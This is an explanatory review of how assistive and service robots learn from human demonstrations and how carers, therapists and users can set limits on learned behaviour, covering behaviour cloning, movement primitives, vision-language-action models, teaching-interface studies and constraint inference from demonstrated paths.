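# Learning from demonstration in assistive and service robots: how experts and end users set limits on learned behaviour

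## How robots learn from people, and who sets the limits

Learning from demonstration trains a robot with examples of a task that a person performs or guides, instead of instructions that an engineer codes. Learning software turns the examples into a policy, the rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. Chernova and Thomaz (2014) wrote in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers* that researchers had studied such methods for more than thirty years. The main reason they gave for the methods is that homes differ too much for any manufacturer to program everything in advance, so the people who live with a robot need a way to adapt it, and most of them cannot program. One of their examples of a household custom is never putting a certain red-handled knife in the dishwasher, because it rusts.

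Prohibitions are awkward to teach through examples. This matters more for assistive robots, which help people with a disability or an illness through daily activities, and for service robots that work close to people, because their prohibitions protect someone's body. Therapists, carers and the people the robot assists often know best what those limits are. How robots learn from examples is much better established than how these people can set limits on a robot, or whether those limits make it safer or more predictable or only make it feel so.

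A carer might need to teach a robot arm fixed to a kitchen table to bring coffee to a woman who can drink from a cup but cannot safely carry a full one. The arm has to pick up the cup at the coffee machine, carry it across the table and set it down within her reach. In doing so, it could tip the cup, carry hot liquid over her lap or put the cup down on her hand. Researchers have worked on similar robots. In *Inferring the Geometric Nullspace of Robot Skills from Human Demonstrations* (2021), the humanoid robot iCub made tea or coffee using skills that people had shown it, and it had to keep the cup upright on the way to the drinker. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) planned drink deliveries for a bartending arm with limits on the angle of its hand and its distance from people.

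### What a demonstration records

*Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, 2025) defines a demonstration as a set of state-action pairs. The state is the robot's sensor readings at one moment, such as joint angles and camera images, and the action is the command that moves the arm between that moment and the next. At ten readings a second, a twelve-second demonstration of fetching coffee yields 120 pairs.

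The contents of the pairs depend on how the carer gives the demonstration. In kinaesthetic teaching, he moves the arm by hand while the joint sensors log the path. In teleoperation, he steers it with a joystick or similar device, and in passive observation, he serves the coffee himself while cameras track his hands. Barekatain, Habibi and Voos (2024), in *A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing*, point out that torque readings from the joints are unreliable while a person is pushing the arm. A kinaesthetic recording therefore captures the path well but force poorly, including the force with which the cup meets the table. Teleoperation captures contact forces better but needs more equipment and practice. In rehabilitation, the force is often what is worth capturing. *Robot-mediated physical Human-Human Interaction in Neurorehabilitation*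 (2025), a position paper, proposes that robots learn from the forces that pass between therapist and patient during physical guidance, so that they learn the therapist's way of assisting or resisting without hard-coded rules.

These recordings don't show why the carer moved in a particular way. The carer may have taken a wide path around the woman's lap because the coffee was hot or because a fruit bowl was in the way, and the 120 pairs can look the same in both cases.

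### Three ways to learn from the recording

Behaviour cloning copies the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. Given $N$ pairs of states $s_i$ and actions $a_i$, training adjusts the internal numbers $\theta$ of the policy $\pi_\theta$ until the recorded actions become as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) reports that behaviour cloning, which trains a robot to copy recorded demonstrations, can produce complex, contact-rich behaviour from hundreds to thousands of demonstrations. It also describes single-task policies as brittle when the task or the room differs from the training data. If someone moves the coffee machine by a hand's width, the robot meets situations that the demonstrations did not cover, and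 one small error can lead to the next.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal behind the actions. In a common form, the software scores each moment with a weighted sum of features, such as the time taken, the height of the cup and its distance from the woman. It searches for weights that score the carer's servings above the alternatives, then computes a policy that earns the highest score. The score still applies when the robot is moved to a new place, so the robot can work out a new route. According to Barekatain and colleagues, the method requires a set of demonstrations, a model of the surroundings, and a robotics expert to engineer the reward. The robot can also only learn preferences about the features it is given, so if the developer supplied none for temperature, no number of demonstrations will make the arm treat hot coffee differently from cold.

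Movement primitives store the shape of a motion. The best-known kind, the dynamic movement primitive, treats each coordinate $y$ of the hand as a damped spring with a learned disturbance:

$$\tau^2 \ddot{y} = \alpha\big(\beta(g - y) - \tau\dot{y}\big) + f(x)$$

The term in brackets pulls the hand towards the goal $g$ and damps its motion so that it does not overshoot. The term $f$, fitted to the demonstration, bends the path into the shape the carer showed. It fades as the clock variable $x$ runs down to zero, so the hand settles at $g$. The constant $\tau$ stretches or shortens the motion in time. One demonstration is enough to fit $f$, and changing $g$ makes the same gesture end somewhere else. *One-Shot Learning for Double-Shot Latte Art* (2026) used this method to transfer a single human pour from a 280 ml cup to a 400 ml one. The method guarantees where the motion ends, but not what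 happens along the way. That may be why Barekatain and colleagues rate it high on explainability and data efficiency but low on safety and robustness.

Probabilistic movement primitives fit a distribution over whole paths, narrow where the demonstrations agree and wide where they differ. They need several demonstrations to estimate that spread. In a coffee-brewing experiment in *Adaptation and Robust Learning of Probabilistic Movement Primitives* (2018), a robot with one training example poured successfully at the taught position and the nearest test position but spilled at all the others. Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, still chose this method for a planned study in which carers will teach two robot arms, because it trains quickly and needs few demonstrations compared with behaviour cloning.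 Barekatain and colleagues call it data-hungry, but they are comparing it with other probabilistic methods.

### What pre-trained models have changed

A carer teaching a robot in 2026 can start with a policy that already has some training. Vision-language-action models begin as models that relate images to text, and developers train them further on robot recordings until they output arm movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the growth of those recordings from 130,000 episodes for an early precursor to tens of thousands of hours, and describe further training on the target robot as the default way to adapt a model to a job. After the Toyota team pre-trained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, the policies matched single-task ones in simulation with less than 30% of the task-specific data. On a real table-laying task, a pre-trained policy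 given 15% of the demonstrations beat one trained from scratch on all of them.

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, report a model that operates an espresso machine without training specific to that task. *HOST* (2026) claims that a robot can learn manipulation skills within seconds from one video of a person. Google's Gemini 4 models, announced in the autumn of 2026, control robot arms by planning the task, then writing and running control code. Kadam and Parsa found no published details of this method.

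This both helps and hinders someone who wants to set limits. The carer has fewer demonstrations to give, but most of what shapes the arm's behaviour now comes from recordings that neither he nor the woman has seen. The data for π0.7 include failed attempts. Annotators scored episodes from one to five for quality and marked segments with mistakes, so an operator can prompt the model to work at high quality and without mistakes. The prompt influences the model's behaviour but does not block any action. Ai and colleagues give a missed grasp and a wrong subtask as examples of mistakes, and neither covers holding a hot cup above someone's lap.

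Scaling up has not removed the brittleness either. Kadam and Parsa cite a test of two widely used models that scored above 90% on a standard set of simulated tasks but 0% when the testers moved the objects slightly. A third model still scored 38% on one part of the test.

### Why copying safe behaviour forbids nothing

Even if the carer demonstrates twenty faultless servings and never tilts the cup beyond 8 degrees, a policy cloned from those servings has no tilt limit.

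One reason is that the training sum has terms only for recorded states. If nobody reached for the cup early during the demonstrations, no term covers the state where the woman does. Any response to that state, including tipping the cup, gives the same training score, so what the arm does depends on how the network happens to generalise.

Even in familiar states, training makes actions absent from the recordings unlikely but does not rule them out. For example, if the policy draws the tilt at each step from a bell curve with a mean of 5 degrees and a standard deviation of 3, a tilt above 15 degrees occurs about once in 2,300 draws. If each serving takes 120 draws and the draws are independent, the robot makes one bad tilt in roughly every nineteen cups of coffee. Real policies are smoother, and many execute only the most likely action, so this example illustrates the mechanism and does not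 estimate the error rate of any actual robot.

The recordings also fit too many rules to show which one applies. A maximum of 8 degrees is compatible with a limit of 10, a limit of 40, or no limit and a carer with a steady hand. Similarly, a hundred recordings of a dishwasher without the red-handled knife look the same whether the owner forbids putting it there or simply left it in a drawer.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) states that imitation in vision-language-action models reproduces the behaviour in the data and does not enforce safety when the robot runs, however good the training. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) tested whether cleaner data would help. It generated 19,700 collision-free demonstrations, evaluated models trained on them alongside models that were not, and still reported "fundamental bottlenecks" in safe manipulation. Careful demonstrations remain worth giving because they make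 errors such as a bad tilt rarer.

### Preferences and constraints

What the twenty servings lack is the difference between a preference and a constraint. A preference is something the robot weighs against other aims and may sacrifice. A constraint is a condition it must not break, whatever it would gain by doing so. The carer would like the arm to keep the cup low over the table if that is convenient, since a low spill splashes less. He also wants it never to tilt the cup past 15 degrees. Written as a planning problem, with $T$ for the seconds a route takes, $h$ for the cup's average height in metres, $\theta(t)$ for its tilt at time $t$ and $w$ for the importance of staying low, the two wishes go in different places:

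$$\min_{\text{route}}\ T + w\,h \qquad \text{subject to}\quad \theta(t) \le 15^\circ \ \text{ at every moment } t$$

Some invented numbers show the effect.

| Route | Time | Average height | Largest tilt | Cost at w = 10 | Cost at w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the fruit bowl | 10 s | 0.1 m | 5° | 11 | 12 |
| Over the fruit bowl | 6 s | 0.4 m | 5° | 10 | 14 |
| Fast swing | 4 s | 0.3 m | 25° | 7 | 10 |

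The fast swing has the lowest cost in both columns, but the constraint rules it out. The preference then decides between the remaining routes, so the arm goes over the bowl at $w = 10$ and around it at $w = 20$. Suppose the developer replaces the constraint with a penalty of 0.1 per degree of tilt. At $w = 10$ the costs become 11.5, 10.5 and 9.5, and the swing has the lowest. Raising the penalty to 0.3 per degree prevents this, but the swing becomes the lowest-cost route again if someone triples the weight on time to speed up the robot. Rewards from inverse reinforcement learning behave like the penalty, because in a weighted sum a large enough gain on one term can outweigh a loss on another.

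A constraint can prevent the robot from finishing its task. If the only free route breaks the limit, the arm has to stop and the woman gets no coffee. The number also has to be right, since a brim-full cup spills well before 15 degrees. The same quantity can be either a preference or an absolute limit. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), people with paralysis said how fast they wanted a kitchen robot to move, how often it should notify them and how far away it should stay. The study treats all three as preferences, but a person who startles easily might mean the distance as an absolute limit.

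### The people and what each of them knows

The woman knows what hurts, what frightens her and how today differs from yesterday. Baraka and colleagues note that a demonstration requires a teacher who can perform the task, so she may be unable to demonstrate anything, but she still has expertise. The researchers in the paralysis study reasoned that their participants could judge a robot's fetching and carrying well because they rely on carers for the same tasks.

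Suppose a robot arm serves a woman coffee in her home. Her carer, whether a relative or a professional, knows the household routine and can demonstrate it to the robot. A therapist knows what she can do physically and what she should avoid, and can pass on some of this without handling the robot. *GRACE* (2025) predicts a person's functional range of motion from the scores of ordinary occupational-therapy assessments, and this prediction could be used to limit how far away the arm places her cup. The developer knows how quickly the arm stops, how hard it can push and how inaccurate its cameras are, but has probably never met her. A bystander, such as a grandchild who runs through the kitchen, has not taught the robot anything and may not appear in its data.

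These are roles, and one person can hold several. The woman and her carer are end users, the people who live with the robot day to day. The therapist is a domain expert, a professional who knows the task or the patient but not robotics. A nurse who works with the arm every morning is both an end user and a domain expert. Roles can also change during the day. A husband who teaches the arm at breakfast is a bystander at lunch when he reaches across the table. Moorman and colleagues define the roles differently, and their care providers include doctors, nurses and therapists as well as any relative, friend or neighbour who sees the older person at least monthly.

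### Where a person can set a limit

Any of these people can act on the robot's behaviour at four points.

- The examples: the carer chooses what to demonstrate, and can carry the cup wide of her lap every time.
- The stated rules: the therapist or the carer gives a limit outright, in words, in a drawing or as a setting such as "15 degrees". Some component then has to hold the arm to it, for instance a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces those that would break a constraint.
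- The corrections: the woman pushes the arm away from her face or tells it to go lower, which may change that one movement, the policy or both.
- The approval of actions: the arm waits with the cup until she presses a button. This is a form of supervised autonomy, in which the robot proposes or takes actions and a person can cancel or replace them.

Different points for setting limits suit different people. Someone who cannot lift a cup can still press a button, and a therapist who visits once a month can set a rule for the robot to follow but cannot approve every serving.

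### Safe, felt to be safe, predictable

Whether any of this works depends on what a study measures. Safety is measured by physical events such as collisions and spills. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) lists such hazards, including excessive force, unsafe closeness to heat and entry into a forbidden space. Task success is a poor substitute because a robot can complete its task and still break a safety condition on the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) collects simulated runs in which this happened. In one, the contact force spiked above its limit for less than one control step. In another, the robot displaced an object that had no part in the task, and the object was still out of place at the end.

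Perceived safety is how safe people say they feel near a robot, which researchers measure with questionnaires. People may feel more or less safe than the physical record supports. A slow arm that carries hot coffee over a user's lap may feel gentle to her, while a fast arm that stays well clear of her may alarm her.

Predictability is how well a person's expectation of the robot matches what it does. A predictable robot can still be unsafe, for example if its arm spills at the same spot every morning. Moorman and colleagues plan to measure something close to predictability, the absolute difference between how well the robot performs and how well its teacher thinks it performs. They will also collect ratings of trust, usability and workload, but none of their three research questions involves counting spills or collisions or measuring forces. The absolute difference also doesn't show whether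 the teacher overestimates or underestimates the robot, which matters in care. If an arm completes 60% of a pouring task, a carer who expected 90% and one who expected 30% both get a score of 0.3, but the carer who expected 90% is the one likely to leave the room while it pours.

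## Collecting demonstrations from carers, patients and other non-engineers

A carer may know how to serve coffee but have never taught a robot. The value of their demonstrations depends partly on the device they use to steer the robot's arm and partly on whether they notice what the robot has failed to learn.

### A teaching session, step by step

In the interface that Moorman and colleagues developed for care providers, the teacher first plans how to divide a task into short skills, then demonstrates each one and chains them into "recipes" for whole tasks. The skills for serving coffee might be gripping the cup, lifting it clear of the machine, carrying it across the table and setting it down. If carrying is a separate skill, the arm can reuse it for tea or soup, whereas a carer who records the whole serving as one movement may have to start again for the next drink. The division also affects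 where a limit can apply. A rule against tilting makes sense while the arm carries a full cup, but it would stop the arm from emptying the dregs into the sink.

Next, the carer demonstrates each skill. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had people perform each task with one hand before teaching it to a one-armed robot. This is useful because most people steady a saucer with their other hand without thinking about it. The researchers also noticed that the more successful teachers seemed to plan the whole task before moving the arm. Demonstrations were less likely to work if the teacher hesitated for a long time, repeatedly turned the gripper or left out the last step.

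The robot then replays the recording with the cup back in its original place. If the replay goes well, the carer knows that the recording is usable, for example that the grip held and the path was clear. He has to move the cup and let the arm try again to find out whether the robot has learned anything more general. If it fails, he adds a demonstration and repeats the test. He stops when he thinks the robot has had enough demonstrations, which novices often misjudge.

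### Guiding by hand, joystick or gesture

Vanc and colleagues compared three ways of demonstrating tasks to a robot arm. Eight people aged 24 to 40 taught the arm to drop a peg into a bowl, touch a measuring point with a probe and wrap a cable around a fixture. For kinaesthetic teaching, they guided the arm by hand while its motors cancelled out its weight. With the joystick method, they steered it with a gamepad. With gestures, they moved a hand above a sensor, and the arm followed for as long as the hand stayed closed.

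Each person used each method to teach every task in two or three layouts, which gave 168 demonstrations. The researchers replayed nearly all of them at least three times, in the same layout as the recording.

| Task | Measure | Kinaesthetic | Joystick | Gesture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | Successful replays | 88.0% | 99.2% | 92.7% |
| Peg | Length of demonstration | 17.4 s | 26.1 s | 38.2 s |
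| Probe | Successful replays | 83.0% | 80.3% | 72.2% |
| Probe | Length of demonstration | 19.5 s | 39.2 s | 41.6 s |
| Cable | Successful replays | 58.1% | 53.1% | 48.8% |
| Cable | Length of demonstration | 24.0 s | 65.3 s | 74.8 s |

The differences in time are large, with cable wrapping taking nearly three times as long with the joystick as by hand. The differences in success rate are much weaker evidence. Eight people each worked with two layouts, giving 16 cable demonstrations per method, so one demonstration changes the success rate by about six percentage points. Kinaesthetic teaching beat the joystick by five points on the cable task, and its lead on the probe task was also smaller than the change a single demonstration would make.

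Participants rated their workload from 1 to 7. Mental demand averaged 1.71 for kinaesthetic teaching, 3.86 for the joystick and 3.71 for gestures. The joystick had the lowest physical demand, at 1.57. These averages fit seven respondents rather than eight (1.71 is 12 divided by 7), so one person may not have filled in the questionnaire. All respondents found kinaesthetic teaching the easiest method, though two would prefer gestures in future. Joystick users had to break each motion into separate shifts and turns. Gesture users complained that the sensor lost track of their hand and that the arm moved up or down when they didn't intend it to. Unintended vertical movement would matter more with a full cup than with a peg.

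Praveena, Subramani and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Input Methods for Human-to-robot Demonstrations*, found the same ranking with a different arm. They asked 24 people aged 21 to 27 to stack foam and Lego blocks. Stacking took an average of 319 seconds when participants guided the arm by hand, 715 seconds when they steered it with a handheld controller, and 44 seconds when they used their bare hands. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, guiding the arm scored 47.5 and remote steering scored 64.2. Participants found guiding the arm physically strenuous and remote steering mentally demanding.

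Their participants' average error in placing the blocks was also about five times as large with remote control as with kinaesthetic teaching. Yet participants' confidence that a robot could learn from their demonstrations did not differ significantly between the methods. A carer's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to which recordings to keep.

Another drawback of guiding by hand, which the success rates do not measure, is that the teacher has to watch the whole arm as well as the gripper. Vanc and colleagues point out that a user can push the robot into a posture that completes the immediate movement but is poorly suited to the replay or the next part of the task. In the kitchen, a carer who is watching the rim of the cup could swing the robot's elbow past the woman's face, and the recording would include that movement.

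### Demonstrating away from the robot

Since people are so much faster with their own hands, Praveena and colleagues built a pair of kitchen tongs with force sensors and markers for motion-capture cameras. Tongs limit a person to a pinch grip much like that of a robot gripper, so a robot could plausibly copy the movements. Stacking with the tongs took 73 seconds, and accuracy did not differ significantly from stacking with bare hands. The tongs record force as well as position, which kinaesthetic teaching does poorly, and the carer does not have to push a heavy robot arm around. However, the prototype needed costly sensors, cables and a room with motion-capture cameras, and software still has to convert the path of the tongs into joint movements that the robot can make.

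Teaching a robot in a virtual kitchen avoids physical risk. Rahmatizadeh, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2018), in *From Virtual Demonstration to Real-World Manipulation Using LSTM and MDN*, designed their method for disabled users, for whom they considered demonstrations at home slow, disruptive and hazardous. For instance, a wheelchair user may be unable to pick up a cup that the robot has dropped. Their demonstrator used a mouse and keyboard to move a simulated gripper, either putting a box on a shelf or pushing it into a marked area.

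One person gave 650 demonstrations of the shelf task and 1,614 of the pushing task. Based on the average recording length, that is roughly one hour and three hours of movement, excluding breaks. The trained controller succeeded in all 20 simulated attempts at the shelf task and 19 of 20 at the pushing task. On a real robot, it succeeded in 16 and 12. Success fell more on the pushing task because that task depends on friction, which the simulation got wrong. A virtual kitchen would also simulate liquid in a cup inaccurately, and it would include the woman's lap only if someone had modelled her.

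The researchers also trained simpler networks on the same demonstrations, and one of these networks failed every attempt at both tasks. A robot may therefore perform badly because of its network, even if the carer taught it well.

### What novice teachers get wrong

Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, give exact definitions of good and bad teaching. Let $B$ be the set of situations in which the task should work, $R$ the set that the robot can handle after training, and $b$ the set of demonstrations. The teacher's efficacy $\varepsilon$ is the share of the task that the robot has learned, and the efficiency $\eta$ divides that share by the number of demonstrations:

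$$\varepsilon = \frac{|R \cap B|}{|B|} \qquad\qquad \eta = \frac{\varepsilon}{|b|}$$

Suppose the cup can stand in any of 20 places on the table. After four demonstrations, the arm can fetch it from 12 of them. Efficacy is 12/20, or 0.6, and efficiency is 0.6/4, or 0.15. The carer now gives a fifth demonstration right beside the first, and the arm can still fetch the cup from only 12 places. Efficacy stays at 0.6, and efficiency drops to 0.6/5, or 0.12.

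Sena and Howard call that fifth demonstration ambiguous, meaning it adds little or nothing to what the robot already has. The eight places from which the arm still fails are undemonstrated states. A teacher who leaves many of them has overestimated how far the robot generalises, while one who gives many ambiguous demonstrations has underestimated how much the robot learned from each example. An incorrect demonstration does not show the task at all, as when the teacher fetches the sugar bowl by mistake.

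Sena and Howard deliberately leave anything the robot has learned beyond the task out of these measures, because in their example, sorting plants from a tray, an arm that can also pick up a plant just outside the tray does no harm. In a kitchen, such extra behaviour can be dangerous. An arm that fetches the cup from all 20 places has an efficacy of 1 even if it also grabs the cup while the woman is drinking from it.

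Some demonstrations are unsafe to replay. Vanc and colleagues judged that about 4% of their 168 demonstrations (roughly seven) could have damaged the robot or the task board if replayed, even though they had given participants guidelines, such as not touching the camera mount. Participants did not have to protect anyone within the robot's reach, so the figure leaves out mistakes that could injure someone, which matter most in care.

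Researchers disagree about what to do with flawed recordings. In *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*, slides on a project that runs until 2028, Begum, Arthanat and LaRoche warn that policies learned from end users' mistakes may be unsafe. They propose finding the bad segments and discarding them before training. Rahmatizadeh and colleagues kept all their recordings, including dropped objects and failed attempts, and found that the robot had learned to correct itself. For example, after missing the box, it pushed again from a different point.

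The two positions are compatible if the carer or the software can tell which mistakes are useful to learn from. A missed grip followed by a second try is worth keeping because it shows the robot how to recover, but a swing over the woman's lap is not, even if the cup arrived without a spill. Begum and colleagues say, though, that they do not yet know how to automatically discard as little data as possible and still learn the best policy. Each discarded segment is a serious loss in a home, where they think even a dozen demonstrations may be too many to ask for. The virtual study used more than fifty times that number for its simpler task.

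### Why replaying the demonstration is not enough guidance

Sena and Howard ran two experiments to see whether feedback helps teachers. In the first, 30 novices with an average age of 35 guided a small robot arm through a flat maze. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting zone, which the researchers divided into 140 test points. Without feedback, participants tended to give too few demonstrations, and only seven taught the robot reasonably well. When a screen showed them after each demonstration which starting points now worked (green) and which did not (red), median efficiency rose from 7.6% to 13.4%. Adding rules about where to demonstrate next raised it to 14%, not a significant further gain.

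For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 36 workers at a plant nursery who sorted plants for a living. Like therapists, these workers were domain experts. They taught a robot arm to pick unhealthy plants out of a tray of 100 and drop them in a bin, in three sessions of up to 15 minutes each.

The workers were in four groups of nine. One group did not see how the robot performed until the end of each session. In the replay group, the robot repeated each demonstration immediately. Workers in the third group could ask the robot to try any plant they liked. In the last group, the robot followed every demonstration by attempting the same five plants, one in each corner of the tray and one in the middle.

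| Feedback during teaching | Mean efficiency | Ambiguous demonstrations | Plants the robot still could not pick (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| Replay of the last demonstration | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| Tests chosen by the teacher | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |
| Five fixed test plants | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |

Replay hardly helped. It shows the robot succeeding in a situation it has just been taught, so the worker learns nothing about the other 99 plants. Letting workers choose their own tests did not help much either, which suggests that people need to learn how to test a robot as well as how to teach it. The five fixed tests made teaching about 1.7 times as efficient as the average of the other groups. (Sena and Howard report this ratio, about 169%, as the improvement.) Replay did help workers avoid demonstrating on the wrong plant. Nobody in the replay group did so, whereas each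 of the other groups did so three or four times.

The last column of the table shows that the group with the best efficiency also left the most plants that the robot could not pick. If the totals cover all three sessions, that is about 31% of the plants, against 18% for the group without feedback. Efficiency is divided by the number of demonstrations, so it favours teachers who give few of them. Each test took about 25 seconds, so the five tests after every demonstration took about two minutes and left time for only a handful of demonstrations in a session. Sena and Howard acknowledge that these workers may have run out of time or stopped too early. The fixed tests would probably work well for a carer with a free afternoon, but a carer with 15 minutes might end up with a robot that fails in more places, although he would have seen some of the failures during the tests.

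### Training people to teach

Another approach is to train the teacher beforehand. In an early study, *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills*, Aoyama and Howard (2021) scored people's demonstrations while they taught, but people retained little of the improvement once the scores stopped.

Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024), in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, had more success with more specific feedback. They ran one experiment with a simulated arm and one with a real arm, each with 32 people whose average age was in the mid to late twenties. The software picked a position for the arm, and the participant indicated the direction and size of the movement it should make from there. In the guided group, an arrow then showed the correct movement. This guidance stopped after eight rounds of practice.

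In simulation, the error in the skill the robot learned was 51% lower right after training than at the start, and 50% lower for a skill the trainees had not practised. On the real arm, the error for the unpractised skill fell by 77%. People in the control groups barely improved. They typically began with movements that pointed at the target but were much too large, and in later rounds most adjusted only the direction. Unlike a score, an arrow shows trainees that a movement is too forceful, which may explain why these trainees retained more than those in the 2021 experiment.

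The method can show the correct arrow only if the researchers already know the correct policy, as they did for reaching a point and reaching a line. Nobody knows the correct policy for serving coffee to a particular woman, so a carer would have to practise on a simple exercise and apply the same habits to the real task. The researchers tested that transfer straight after the training, whereas a carer might teach a new task months later.

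In a similar experiment, better teaching did not clearly improve the robot's performance. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) taught ten people to rate a robot's movements on a slider instead of demonstrating them. The trainees had to learn, for instance, to give a large movement a low rating even if it reached the target, because the reward discourages large actions. Their ratings for an unpractised skill came 64% closer to the ideal. The robot's error on that skill fell by 70%, a figure the paper's summary includes, but this change was not statistically significant ($p = 0.27$). The researchers suggest that several different policies can earn the same reward on that task, which would make the robot's performance an imprecise measure of the teaching.

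People may also improve through practice alone. In *How Non-experts Kinesthetically Teach a Robot over Multiple Sessions* (Aliasghari, Ghafurian and colleagues, 2024), 28 people who had never taught a robot before guided a humanoid through cleaning tasks. Each person taught four tasks in each of five sessions, without instruction or an experimenter in the room. This setting resembles a home more closely than any of the training experiments, since a carer will usually have nobody to ask. The group has reported that teaching became faster with experience and that success improved significantly for some of the tasks.

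*How do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* followed 40 people over 200 sessions with a mobile robot that kept learning between sessions. Teaching styles varied widely, and experts taught differently from non-experts, but style did not affect the robot's performance. Developers may therefore not need to make every carer follow the same routine, provided that the demonstrations cover the task.

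### The Georgia Tech study of care providers

None of these experiments put professional carers in a home. In August 2026, Moorman and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology published a plan to do that. The paper reports no results. They will recruit people who care for older adults and have no background in robotics or computer science. The carers will teach a pair of robot arms in the Aware Home, a laboratory built as a real house, over up to three visits and without live help from an expert.

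On the first visit, which is for training, the carer tries to divide a household task into skills, then watches a video of the best division and another of an expert demonstrating each skill. On the second visit, the carer teaches new tasks and gets feedback from the real robot carrying out what it has learned, an augmented-reality preview and a language model's comments on the plan. On the third, the carer invents tasks and teaches them with the same feedback. The tasks vary in whether they need one arm or both.

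One group of carers will attend all three visits, and the other will skip the first. The researchers will compare how much of each task the robots complete, how well the carers predict this, and how the carers rate the experience. A difference between the groups will be hard to interpret, because carers who skip the training also miss a visit of practice. The researchers plan to adjust for the number of visits, the time spent and the number of demonstrations, but the two groups will also do different tasks on, for example, their second visits. Giving the second group the practice without the videos would have separated the effect of the videos from that of the practice.

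The recordings may be as useful as the comparison. Moorman and colleagues intend to publish the arm movements, video and audio from up to eleven household settings per carer, with six tasks in each. Other researchers could then measure how much carers vary their demonstrations when nobody prompts them, and how often the arm passes close to where a person would sit.

### Who the teachers were

The experiments in five papers (Vanc et al.; Praveena et al.; Sena and Howard; Zhu et al.; Sun et al.) had 192 participants in total. None of the papers mentions a disabled participant, and none of the experiments specifically recruited older people. The average ages they give are between 24 and 37. Rahmatizadeh and colleagues had disabled users in mind, but they do not say whether their single demonstrator had a disability. They said they were still working on collecting two or three demonstrations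 from each of several disabled users. The Georgia Tech study will recruit carers of older adults but not the people they care for, though some of the carers may be old themselves.

This matters most for the ranking of the methods, because kinaesthetic teaching came out as the fastest and least demanding way to steer a robot among people who could push an arm around for as long as the task required. Vanc and colleagues acknowledge that it takes sufficient physical ability. The woman in the kitchen, who cannot safely carry a full cup, may not be able to guide a robot arm across the table either. A joystick would take less physical effort, but it required more than a minute of concentration for a task that others did by hand in 24 seconds, and no one has measured how that changes with fatigue or a weak grip. If her hand shakes, a gesture sensor may pass the tremor on to the robot arm. The recording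 will also contain every detour she makes because she cannot reach further, and learning software may wrongly treat these physical limits as prohibitions.

For now, these results are better evidence about young, able-bodied carers than about the people the robots assist. In many homes, the carer would have to demonstrate while the person being assisted watches the tests and says what they do not want. What that person could rule out would then depend on which tests they saw, and the nursery workers chose their tests badly even though they knew the job. It would be safer for the robot to work through a fixed set of cup positions, including those nearest to where the person sits, with cold water in the cup and the chair empty.

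## Inferring what is forbidden from demonstrations

Suppose a laptop stands on the table between the coffee machine and the woman. The shortest route for the cup is over the laptop, but the carer always takes the coffee around it. If he is competent and does not want to waste time, something probably forbids the shorter route. Constraint inference turns this reasoning into a calculation. It uses the same kind of recordings as behaviour cloning, but also assumes that the demonstrator chose a good route from those allowed. Any better routes he did not take are then evidence of a rule against them.

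The calculation needs a model of the possible routes and a reward that scores each one. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes two main families of method. Constrained inverse optimal control examines the shape of a demonstrated path for signs that a limit constrained it. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning searches for the constraints that make the demonstrations likely.

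### Finding a limit from a bend in the path

Constrained inverse optimal control infers what is forbidden from bends in the path of the cup. Similarly, a string pulled tight across a table runs straight until it meets a mug, and the bend shows where the mug is and on which side of the string.

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations that mathematicians use to recognise the solution of a constrained problem, express this idea in general form. A path is locally optimal if no small permitted change would improve it. So if a small change at some point would improve a locally optimal path, a constraint must rule out that change, and the path must be touching the constraint there.

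In symbols, let $J$ be the cost of the path, $x_t$ the position of the cup at moment $t$, and $c$ an unknown function that is positive wherever the cup must not go. Leaving out the terms for the robot's own mechanics, the conditions are:

$$\nabla_{x_t} J + \lambda_t \nabla c(x_t) = 0, \qquad c(x_t) \le 0, \qquad \lambda_t \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_t\, c(x_t) = 0$$

The number $\lambda_t$ measures how strongly the constraint pushes back at that moment. By the last condition, it is zero unless the cup is exactly on the boundary, where $c(x_t) = 0$. By the first condition, this push cancels the pull towards a path with a lower objective value.

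For example, suppose the carer moves the cup from (0, 0) to (4, 0) through (2, 1), with coordinates in decimetres. Let the cost be the sum of the squared distances between successive points, as in Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*. This path costs 5 + 5 = 10, whereas a path through (2, 0) would cost 4 + 4 = 8. At (2, 1) the gradient of the cost is (0, 4), so moving the cup closer to the straight line would reduce the cost. The carer did not move it closer, so $\lambda_t$ cannot be zero, the cup must be on a boundary, and the forbidden region must lie on the side nearer the line. The rule "stay at least 1 dm from the line" fits, with $c = 1 - y$ and $\lambda_t = 4$.

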